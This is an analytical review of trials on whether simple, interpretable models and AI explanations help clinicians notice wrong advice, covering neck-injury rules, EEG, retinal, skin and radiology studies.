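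The formula also doesn't explain why clinicians would catch more or fewer errors. A simple model's extra mistakes might be easy to notice, for example if they all involve an obvious item missing from the score, or they might look more plausible than its other mistakes. We therefore can't assume that the average catch rate for one model applies to another.

Correcting a fault like the asthma error during model review, before the hospital uses the model, lowers *e* no matter how attentive the doctors are. In the example, removing 20 of the simple model's 120 errors would close the gap.

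The formula compares two models with each other but doesn't compare either with clinicians working alone. If clinicians alone would make only 110 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, using even the complex model, which leads to 115, would make care worse.

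## Do simple and interpretable models improve clinicians' decisions in trials?

At least one simple bedside rule has improved clinicians' decisions in a trial, and so have some neural networks that are interpretable by design. But most of these studies compare an interpretable model with no model, so the improvement may only show that clinicians benefit from accurate advice, whether or not they can see how the model produced it.

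### A neck injury rule in 12 hospitals

Canadian emergency departments treat about 185,000 alert and stable trauma patients a year who might have injured their necks, but only 0.9% have a neck fracture (Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007, *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*). Doctors are afraid of missing a fracture, so they X-ray many people who turn out to be unhurt. The Canadian C-Spine Rule is a short decision rule for identifying patients who don't need an X-ray.

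*Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* describes how researchers built the rule. Doctors at ten hospitals checked 8,924 patients for 20 standard findings before any X-ray. The researchers kept the findings that predicted serious injury and that two doctors examining the same patient usually agreed on. They combined these by recursive partitioning, which splits patients into smaller and smaller groups, as a decision tree does. The rule sorts patients into high, medium and low risk, and doctors also test whether low-risk patients can move their necks.

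Among those 8,924 patients, the rule identified all 151 who had an important neck injury. It also flagged about 5,040 of the other 8,773 for X-rays, but following it would still have reduced the share of patients X-rayed from 77% to 58%.

Nearly all of the rule's mistakes are therefore unnecessary X-rays. A doctor who follows it without thinking exposes some patients to needless radiation but rarely sends an injured one home. The rule is safe mainly because its developers designed it to miss almost no injuries, so patients depend much less than Ms Brandt did on a doctor noticing its mistakes. However, the developers obtained these figures from the same patients they had used to build the rule, and with only 151 injuries they could not exclude a miss rate of 2%. At that rate, the rule would miss about 33 fractures a year among Canada's 185,000 patients.

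Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, then tested the rule in a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals at random instead of individual patients. This design suits a simple rule because a doctor who has learned the rule for one patient will still know it when treating the next. The researchers matched 12 university and community emergency departments in pairs and compared departments with and without an active programme to implement the rule. Neck imaging fell significantly in the departments with a programme compared with the controls (*P* < 0.001). The researchers recorded no missed fractures and no adverse outcomes.

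This is direct evidence that a simple rule can improve doctors' decisions. The evidence that imaging fell is stronger than the evidence that the rule is safe, because only about nine in every 1,000 of these patients have a fracture that the rule could miss.

An imaging rate also doesn't measure how often doctors depart from the rule. Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray for a patient whom the rule clears and dangerously skips one for a patient whom the rule flags. The imaging rate is the same as if the doctor had followed the rule for both patients.

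The trial also doesn't show whether it helped that doctors could read the rule, because nobody tested a version in which doctors entered the same findings into a computer that displayed only "X-ray" or "no X-ray".

Simplicity may have helped because people can use a short rule anywhere, which is unrelated to catching errors. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned trial in which paramedics apply the C-Spine Rule themselves and take low-risk patients to hospital without immobilising their necks. Groups of paramedics start using the rule at different times, in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

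### A network that compares brain recordings

Intensive care units use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures that may have no outward signs. Doctors can't interpret these recordings with a short list of questions. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a neural network that sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. Barnett also led the work on the mammography network that Grote discusses, and Rudin is one of the paper's senior authors.

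The team had 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients, labelled by 124 experts and trained annotators, and used about half of the recordings to train the network. They treated the label most raters chose for each recording as the correct answer. The task is hard even for experts, and two raters labelling the same recording agreed only 52% of the time on average.

The network works by comparison. It converts a new recording into a list of 1,275 numbers, then compares the list with those of stored recordings from earlier patients, called prototypes. For each class *c*, it calculates

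score(*c*) = Σ *s*ⱼ × *a*ⱼ(*c*)

- *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the new recording and prototype *j*. It is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers, so it equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction.
- *a*ⱼ(*c*) is the prototype's affinity for the class, which is how strongly a resemblance to that prototype counts for or against it.

The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. In one example, the display lists three prototypes that support "lateralized periodic discharges", a pattern of repeated discharges on one side of the brain. They contribute 0.911 × 0.430 = 0.392, 0.900 × 0.371 = 0.334 and 0.760 × 0.548 = 0.417 to the score. A clinician can look at the three old recordings, see how experts classified them, and judge whether the new one resembles them. Some prototypes belong to two classes because a recording can fall between a seizure and a milder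 pattern.

These sums are the network's actual calculation, so Rudin's objection that explanations misrepresent the model doesn't apply to them. But only the last steps are interpretable. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to infer how features such as the height and spacing of the waves affect the similarity the network calculates between two recordings. If the network wrongly rates two recordings as similar, a clinician can reject the comparison only by noticing that they look different, which takes some skill at reading EEGs.

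### Eight readers and 100 recordings

To test whether the network helps people, the researchers invited 13 clinical staff to classify 100 recordings, and eight finished. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, such as neurology and dermatology. None was an EEG expert. After some basic training, each person classified the same recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without, in random order.

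The readers did not have the full display. They saw the new recording, one similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions.

The readers' average accuracy rose from 47% without the network to 71% with it. All eight readers improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. They recognised 45% of the seizures without help and 65% with it. Practice explains little of the improvement, because the three readers who had the network's help first were still 20 points more accurate with it than without it, while the other five gained 27 points. Readers took longer with help, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25, though times varied widely.

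The improvement is large, but the study can't show that the prototypes caused it, because no group saw the bar chart alone. People who are right less than half the time have a lot to gain from any accurate prediction, so a black box with the same bar chart might have helped them just as much.

The researchers also did not report separately how well readers did when the network was wrong, so the study gives no rate of error detection or over-reliance. Readers agreed with each other more often with the network's help (62% of the time, compared with 47%), but agreement would rise whether they were following its correct answers or its mistakes. One reader commented that the system struggled most with finding comparable recordings. A poor match could warn a reader that the prediction is unreliable, which would be an advantage of prototypes, but the study didn't test this.

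The recordings were also easier than those in an ordinary hospital, because the researchers chose ones on which the experts largely agreed. The network probably made fewer mistakes on them than it would in practice. At a second hospital, its average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 at the first.

Barnett and colleagues also found that their network was more accurate than SPaRCNet, a black box from an earlier study. Its AUC for seizures was 0.87, against 0.86 for SPaRCNet, and the biggest gap was 0.93 against 0.90, for lateralized periodic discharges. This supports Rudin's claim that an interpretable network need not lose accuracy. It is weak evidence that interpretability improves accuracy, because the new network started from SPaRCNet's weights, received further training and combined five 10-second stretches of each recording, while SPaRCNet was designed to use one. More importantly, nobody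 in the reader study used SPaRCNet, so we can't tell which network would lead clinicians to better decisions.

### Eye doctors with predictions, then with explanations

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It tested doctors alone, with a network's predictions, and with both the network's predictions and its explanations. The EEG study lacked one of these conditions.

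Their network divides a photograph of the retina into small overlapping patches and gives each patch a score for signs of disease. It averages the scores and converts the average into a probability. Because each patch contributes separately, a map of the scores shows exactly which places raised the result. The training process minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute patch scores),

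so a larger λ leaves fewer patches with any influence and makes the map easier to read.

The researchers describe the interpretable network's accuracy as comparable to that of a standard black box, at 90.6% of test images against 91.4%. By the published rates, the interpretable network missed about 535 of 1,838 diseased eyes and the black box about 432, while the interpretable network raised about 50 fewer false alarms. In a screening programme, the harm from missing about 100 more cases may outweigh the benefit of a readable map.

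About 94% of the places the map highlighted contained a lesion that eye doctors had marked, compared with 66% of those highlighted by a post-hoc method applied to the black box.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, then judged whether eyes were healthy or diseased. Each task used 60 images, with 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the images so that the network was wrong about 15 of them. In the third task, the explanations were up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious places. The figures for moderate disease in the table are calculated from the others.

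| | Doctors alone | With predictions | With predictions and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Correct, moderate disease | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Average time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which added almost 15 percentage points. The boxes added fewer than three more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the study had compared only the first and last columns, as the EEG study did, the whole 17.5-point gain would have appeared to come from interpretability.

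The boxes may still have helped with mild disease, where the signs are tiny. Out of 120 decisions on these cases, doctors got 14 more right with boxes than with predictions alone. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but it is plausible, since a box can direct a doctor to a spot they would otherwise have missed. Doctors also worked about a quarter faster with the boxes. Some of that might be due to practice, because the paper doesn't mention shuffling the order of the three tasks.

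### Fewer wrongful overrides, but no sign of more errors caught

For images that the network got wrong, Djoumessi and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors working alone, with predictions, and with predictions and boxes. The improvement came from images that the network got right.

The two kinds of help therefore seem to have reduced doctors' mistakes when the network had the right answer. That is a benefit, but it doesn't support the claim that seeing a model's reasons helps clinicians notice when the model is wrong.

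It is also reassuring that the boxes did no detectable harm, given what happened when people saw the weights of the apartment model. But the study collected too few decisions to support the researchers' conclusion that the network's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions. Six doctors each judged 15 wrong outputs per task, and those 90 decisions are enough to reliably detect a change of about 20 percentage points but not a smaller one. If the boxes had lowered the share of errors that doctors caught from 50% to 40%, the researchers would probably have missed it.

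The paper also reports a highly significant advantage for boxes over predictions alone on images that the network got right (*p* < 0.0001). This is hard to explain, because the boxes led to only about ten more correct decisions among all 360, and accuracy on the images that the network got wrong hardly changed. An advantage of about ten out of the 270 decisions on images it got right would not normally be so significant. The overall figures are a safer guide to how much the boxes helped.

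Even if the boxes clearly helped doctors, that would not show that displaying a score's weights is useful. The boxes show a doctor where to look in an image, and the doctor can then check that spot directly. The weights in a points score don't point to anything new in the patient, so a doctor who sees that old age adds two points still has to think of the chemotherapy without help.

### Reasons that clinicians found implausible

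A study in two Chinese hospitals offers better evidence that clinicians can notice faulty reasoning. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians, including nurses and medical students. The 13 in nephrology judged whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and the three in obstetrics judged the risk of premature birth in women expecting more than one baby.

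AICare uses a neural network, rather than a simple model, to predict the risk at each visit and assign an importance to every test result. The clinician sees a curve of the risk over time, a ranked list of factors, and a summary that a language model writes as a post-hoc explanation. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary table of the same records. The researchers included some patients for whom the network's prediction was wrong.

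The accuracy comparison included only eight clinicians, all from one nephrology department. They gave 25 correct answers out of 40 (62.5%) with the table and 29 out of 40 (72.5%) with AICare, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.62). The network itself was right about eight of the ten patients. The five senior clinicians went from 14 correct answers with the table to 20 with AICare, and the three junior ones went from 11 to 9, but there were too few answers to conclude much from either change.

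Confidence, measured in all 16 clinicians, showed a statistically significant rise from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Clinicians also reported that the work was less demanding. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to clinicians being able to check the system's evidence. But people who feel surer without clearly being right more often may also be less likely to recheck their decisions when the system misleads them.

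The interviews are more favorable to readable models. One chief physician distrusted AICare after seeing it prioritize cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted what she knew. A senior nurse suspected that it gave too much weight to uric acid. Another chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned a digestive disease that was not in the patient's record. All three could object because the system displayed its reasons.

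But none of these objections shows that a clinician caught a wrong prediction. A network can put too much weight on uric acid and still be right about the patient, and rejecting its prediction would then be a wrongful override. The language model added the digestive disease by mistake in its summary, so that error came from the explanation. To find out whether such doubts help, researchers would have to compare how often clinicians had them about right predictions and about wrong ones.

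Seeing the system's reasons sometimes had the opposite effect. One doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said that the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking. The interview alone can't show whether what she learned was true.

In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, the nine senior ones inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three junior ones. That fits what happened with the nurse and the chief physicians, who needed medical knowledge to see that a reason was odd. Junior staff have less of that knowledge, so they might benefit least from seeing the reasons, although three people are too few to be sure.

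### Comparing simple and complex models fairly

The four studies used different comparisons, and only one can separate explanations from predictions.

| Study | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stiell and colleagues | A programme to promote a rule, or no programme | The rule and the programme together |
| Barnett and colleagues | Network with a prototype, or no help | Prediction and prototype together |
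| Djoumessi and colleagues | No help, prediction, or prediction with boxes | Prediction and boxes separately |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole system, or a table of records | Prediction, charts and text together |

None of them randomised clinicians between a simple model and a complex one, and the Swedish mammography trial didn't either. Trials of post-hoc explanations often include a group that sees only predictions, but the explanations are usually of a complex model. The apartment experiments come closest to the right design, but their participants were lay people.

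A clinical version could have the same four groups, with doctors using a simple or a complex model whose workings are either visible or hidden. If both models gave the same predictions, as in the apartment experiments, the trial would measure only the effect of how the models look, whereas letting each model make its own predictions would measure the combined effect of accuracy and appearance. London would prefer the second design, because a hospital choosing between two products needs to know which leads to better care.

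Either trial would need many more wrong outputs than these studies had. In the earlier example, the simple model matched the complex one if clinicians caught 41% of its errors instead of 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 decisions about wrong outputs in each group, and more if the same few doctors made many of them. If the model is wrong about one patient in ten, that means roughly 2,900 cases per group.

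Researchers can use fewer cases if they include a larger share that the model gets wrong, as Djoumessi and colleagues did. But doctors who see a model get a quarter of their cases wrong may start checking it more carefully than they would in a clinic, where it is usually right.

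## What happens when clinicians see explanations of wrong advice?

Clinicians who get wrong advice with an explanation usually do about as badly as those who get the wrong advice alone. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of complex models with post-hoc explanations, such as heat maps, so it applies to simple models only by analogy.

### How strong the analogy is

The analogy is weak when the explanation misrepresents the model, because the points on a score card can't do that. A score card also shows how much each item counts, while a heat map shows only which parts of an image mattered.

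The analogy is stronger for the next step, when the clinician decides whether to believe the model's answer. With either kind of model, the clinician has an answer, some reasons for it and a patient to consider. Clinicians who overlook visibly bad reasons in a heat map, or accept an answer more readily because it comes with reasons, may well do the same with a score. The studies are therefore fair evidence of how clinicians respond to reasons in general, but poor evidence of how well they would read a model's weights.

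Few studies have examined this question. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of explainable AI for skin cancer in which 27 of 29 studies used post-hoc methods. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites another review in which only three of 37 studies measured how explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

### Models biased by age, weight and a blurred X-ray

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave a faulty model to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of them saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

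Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Two cases had no model predictions and served as a baseline. Six included a model's predictions, and one included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

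In three of the six cases the model was an ordinary one. In the other three it was biased, in one of these ways:

- It rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.
- It rated heart failure as likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or higher.
- It rated COPD as likely if the X-ray was blurred.

The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray. The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, so an attentive clinician could see a reason to distrust the prediction.

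| Model and display | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased predictions, far more than they gained with the ordinary ones. Heat maps recovered only about two of those points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). This result rules out heat maps undoing the whole loss, but they might undo more than half of it.

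The heat maps also did no detectable harm, unlike the visible weights in the apartment-price experiments. Clinicians who saw them were slightly more accurate with both kinds of model. They seem to have either paid little attention to the heat maps or not known how to interpret them. Most hospital doctors aren't radiologists, and someone who seldom reads X-rays closely may not realise that a highlighted area is irrelevant.

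Half of the outputs in this experiment came from biased models, so clinicians may have been more careful than they would be in practice. On the other hand, they had only a written case and could not examine the patient or order another test.

### Moles and four kinds of help

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on both lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the results below are from the preprint.

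In the first experiment, 623 members of the public had a short lesson on the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A neural network classified ten of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw its predictions and confidence scores. One group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

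GPT-4V, a language model, wrote the explanations but took no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the network's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to list the visible features that supported that answer. In one case the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V noted that the two halves of the mole did not match. The mole did look somewhat abnormal, so the explanation was plausible even though the diagnosis was wrong.

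Half of the participants decided on their own before seeing the network's answer, and their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Help | All images | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
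| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the network was right also lowered it most when the network was wrong. This would happen if explanations simply made people follow the network more often. The evidence is strongest for written explanations, where the gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions on accuracy was 11.3 points wider than with predictions alone (*p* = 0.032).

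Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the network was usually right. Compared with a prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the network was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *e* is the share of images the network gets wrong, the two effects cancel when

(1 − *e*) × 4.8 = *e* × 6.5

which gives an *e* of about 42%. The network was wrong on only 17% of the images. An explanation that makes people worse at catching errors can therefore still make them more accurate on average, so a study that reports only average accuracy will miss the problem.

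The average combines an 11-point rise in accuracy for harmless moles with a half-point rise for melanomas, and the half-point rise could easily be chance. The network's help reduced false alarms but did not clearly help people find more cancers.

People also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the network was right but its explanation was poor, poor written explanations still raised accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs did. Participants were right to follow the network in those cases, but they can't have done so because its explanations were good.

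### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. Most photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a skin lymphoma. The network was right about 79% of the time.

On their own, the physicians put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases. The network's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. A prediction alone added the most (25.8 points) and a written explanation added the least (17.7). Heat maps and similar photographs fell in between. The difference between the best and the worst could be due to chance.

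When the network was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice. In Zewe's MIT account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it.

But the physicians' initial diagnoses were usually wrong, so wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. Suppose a physician thinks a Lyme disease rash is psoriasis, then changes the answer to eczema on the network's advice. This counts as over-reliance under the broader definition, but a comparison of accuracy can't detect it because both answers are wrong. Only physicians who started with the right answer could become less accurate, so accuracy could fall by about 11.5 points at most, and by less if the network's mistakes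 were on the hardest cases.

The result can prove little, as a rough calculation shows. The lay people started at about 70% and lost between 14.6 and 21.1 points when the network was wrong. If they were about as accurate on those images as on the others, they lost 21% to 30% of their right answers to wrong advice. Physicians started at 11.5%, so if they were exactly as easy to mislead, they would have lost only 2.4 to 3.5 points.

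The experiment was too small to detect such a loss. About 76 physicians decided before seeing the network's answer, or about 19 for each kind of help if the groups were equal. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, or about 48 per group. On their own, the physicians in each group would have got about five or six of these cases right, so a 30% loss would be one or two correct answers.

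The physicians also often failed to take good advice. Even with help, they put the right disease first in only about 33% of cases, although the network was right in 79%, so they put its correct answer first in at most 42% of the cases where it was right. The right disease was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many listed it second or third. People who are slow to adopt any advice will also adopt wrong advice less often, but this doesn't show that they can tell right advice from wrong.

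### Students, physicians and deference

Physicians and lay people did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the network more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence than the comparison with lay people that expertise protects people from wrong advice.

One measure behind that comparison is less convincing. The researchers call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the network was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and about seven points higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

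However, people can meet this definition without deferring at all. A physician who ignored the network and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both of two images wrong, and could easily count as deferential if the network was also wrong about both. For a lay person who is right 70% of the time, the chance is only 9%. On the physicians' task, the definition therefore includes many people who simply didn't know the answer.

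The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the network's answer. Among lay people, their accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Some difference is expected, because participants had to get a hard image right to avoid being labelled deferential. The people who most need help may still be the easiest to mislead, since they know least about when to disagree.

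### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

The other half of the participants in both experiments saw the network's answer with the photograph. After these participants made a diagnosis, the researchers hid the network's answer and asked them to reconsider, so both halves had two attempts at each image.

Deciding before seeing the network's answer made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people who decided first were half a point more accurate than those who saw the answer first, and physicians who decided first were two points less accurate than physicians who saw it first. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

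More people counted as deferential when they saw the network first. Among lay people, the share was about 8 points higher on average. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. After adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds, that increase was 12 points (*p* = 0.15), and physicians who saw only a prediction showed almost no difference. None of the increases among lay people or physicians was statistically significant after such adjustments.

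The preprint's abstract goes further, reporting that seeing the network's advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the advice was wrong. It calls this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The result is consistent with anchoring, but the skin study alone is weak support for making that order a rule.

Because of this order, the results for each kind of explanation come from people who had already made up their minds. That should make wrong advice less harmful, but lay people still lost up to 21 points.

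### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result among specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, they asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

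Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The ranked list gave no clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong advice don't show this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis with a short text did so 25% of the time when the text was correct and 31% when it was also wrong. Radiologists who saw a ranked list did much worse, agreeing with its wrong first choice in 63% of cases when the explanation was correct and 80% when it was not.

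These rates come from a few cases, and not always the same ones. GPT-4 was wrong about four cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a single diagnosis, and seven when it ranked five possible diagnoses. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without any advice.

The reasoning group had better advice, which could explain part of its advantage. It still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. In the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning group scored about 94% and the single-diagnosis group about 90%, but the difference was not significant. This second comparison is fairer, but it leaves out many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

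The result for the ranked list is perhaps the most surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on the first one. A list from a model may have the opposite effect if it makes them think someone has already ruled out the alternatives.

### Explanations that point to a place

Explanations can also make people agree faster. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, while others saw a comparison with a typical example of the disease, much like the stored recordings in the EEG network.

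When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the comparison. When it was wrong, they were right about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation. Physicians who saw a marked area also trusted the advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong, judging by how they agreed or disagreed with it. Both radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine showed this pattern.

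Physicians were right only a quarter of the time, but the experiment can't show that they would have caught more errors without explanations, because no group saw advice without one. It can show that one kind of explanation works differently from another.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, compared advice with and without an explanation. Healthcare workers estimated patients' risk of a heart attack, saw a system's estimate, and could then revise their own. They moved further towards the system's estimate when it came with an explanation. This measure, called weight of advice, doesn't show whether the explanation helped them tell good advice from bad.

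### Doctors may not look at the explanation

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested 19 intensive care doctors in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin, while a researcher acted as the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation with explanations and could change their prescriptions. Some recommendations were unsafe. In a pilot, other doctors had agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

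Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked longer at a recommendation when it was unsafe, but not noticeably longer at its explanation. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong from the dose itself and what they knew about the patient. There was also no relation between how useful they said the explanations were and how much they looked at them.

The experiment included only 19 doctors, so it could have missed a modest effect. But Chanda and colleagues describe a similar problem in dermatology, where participants in an earlier large study mostly ignored the explanations. If doctors don't look at a heat map, it can't help or mislead them, which would fit the small differences that Jabbour and colleagues found.

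Weights on a score card are harder to ignore when the doctor has to add them up, so they may help or harm decisions more than heat maps do.

### Expertise and difficult cases

The experiments give some reason to think that experts are harder to mislead, but how often experts follow wrong advice can also depend on how a system presents it. Medical students followed the network's advice more than physicians did. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis less than a third of the time when it was the only one offered, but most of the time when it was first on a list.

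Expertise probably helps only when the clinician knows something that contradicts the model's answer. Xu and colleagues looked at the photographs on which people and the network differed most. The network did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A person who notices something odd in a photograph can discount the network's answer, but in a subtle case nothing looks odd, so the person has no warning that the answer may be wrong.

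The difficulty of a case therefore affects both how far accuracy can fall and how easily wrong advice can sway the clinician. On an easy case, the clinician is likely to have the right answer already, so accuracy can fall a long way, but the advice has to overcome a confident opinion. On a hard case, accuracy has less room to fall, but the clinician has little knowledge with which to judge the advice. Accuracy can fall furthest in between, when clinicians are often right but not sure, as the lay people sorting moles were after a short lesson. Ms Brandt's case could be of this kind for a tired doctor who knows that chemotherapy matters but sees a score of 0 on the screen.

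### What explanations might still do

The best results for explanations come from studies of dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues built a system that uses dermatologists' own terms to name the features it recognises, and marks where they are. In their first study, it raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that doctors identified correctly. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had its explanations.

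Dermatologists gained an average of 2.8 points from explanations they could understand. Results varied, with 34 improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The average gain doesn't show that they caught more errors.

Explanations may also help clinicians judge how sure to be of a diagnosis. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians' confidence had little relation to their accuracy without the network (a correlation of 0.08) but a moderate one with written explanations (0.49). Written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy even when the network was wrong, whereas the other kinds of help made the match worse. For lay people, by contrast, written explanations made the match worse when the network was wrong. A physician who realises that a diagnosis is doubtful can ask a colleague or order a test, even without knowing what is wrong with the advice, but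 participants could not do either in these experiments.

A defender of explanations can also argue that researchers have tested bad ones. The written explanations for skin disease could only support the network's answer, because researchers had instructed GPT-4V to list reasons for it. A heat map needs an expert to interpret it. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that researchers still have much work to do in developing explanations that clinicians can understand. On this view, the failure of heat maps is weak evidence of what a clear and accurate account of a model would achieve.

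This reply is particularly strong for simple models. The biased models in Jabbour's experiment behaved much like one-line rules, such as "pneumonia is likely if the patient is 80 or older". The heat maps showed these rules as coloured patches on an X-ray. A points score would have shown the rule in words, and clinicians might have rejected it at once.

Clinicians would surely have rejected the rule about blurred X-rays. The rules about age and obesity would have looked more sensible on a score card, because old age does make pneumonia more common and obesity does raise the risk of heart failure. To catch the mistake, a clinician would have to notice that the rule gave age or weight far too much influence for this patient. People failed at a similar task when they could see that each bathroom added $350,000. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment, showing one group the written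 rule, another a heat map and a third only the prediction.

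## Do experts find the mistakes of simple models when they review them?

Even if busy doctors miss a model's mistakes, experts might remove them in a review, so that doctors could use the model's predictions without checking each one. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a main advantage of transparent models and tests whether doctors can do such a review.

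### Doctors who could read the graphs but disagreed about them

The model predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. It was a generalized additive model, the type that revealed the asthma error. The researchers chose eight of its 68 graphs, four that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. Twelve doctors at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, watched a ten-minute introduction. For each graph, they then judged whether several statements were true, such as that 35 breaths a minute carried a lower risk than 30, and decided whether the graph should stay in the model.

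They judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. But they did not agree on which graphs to keep. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

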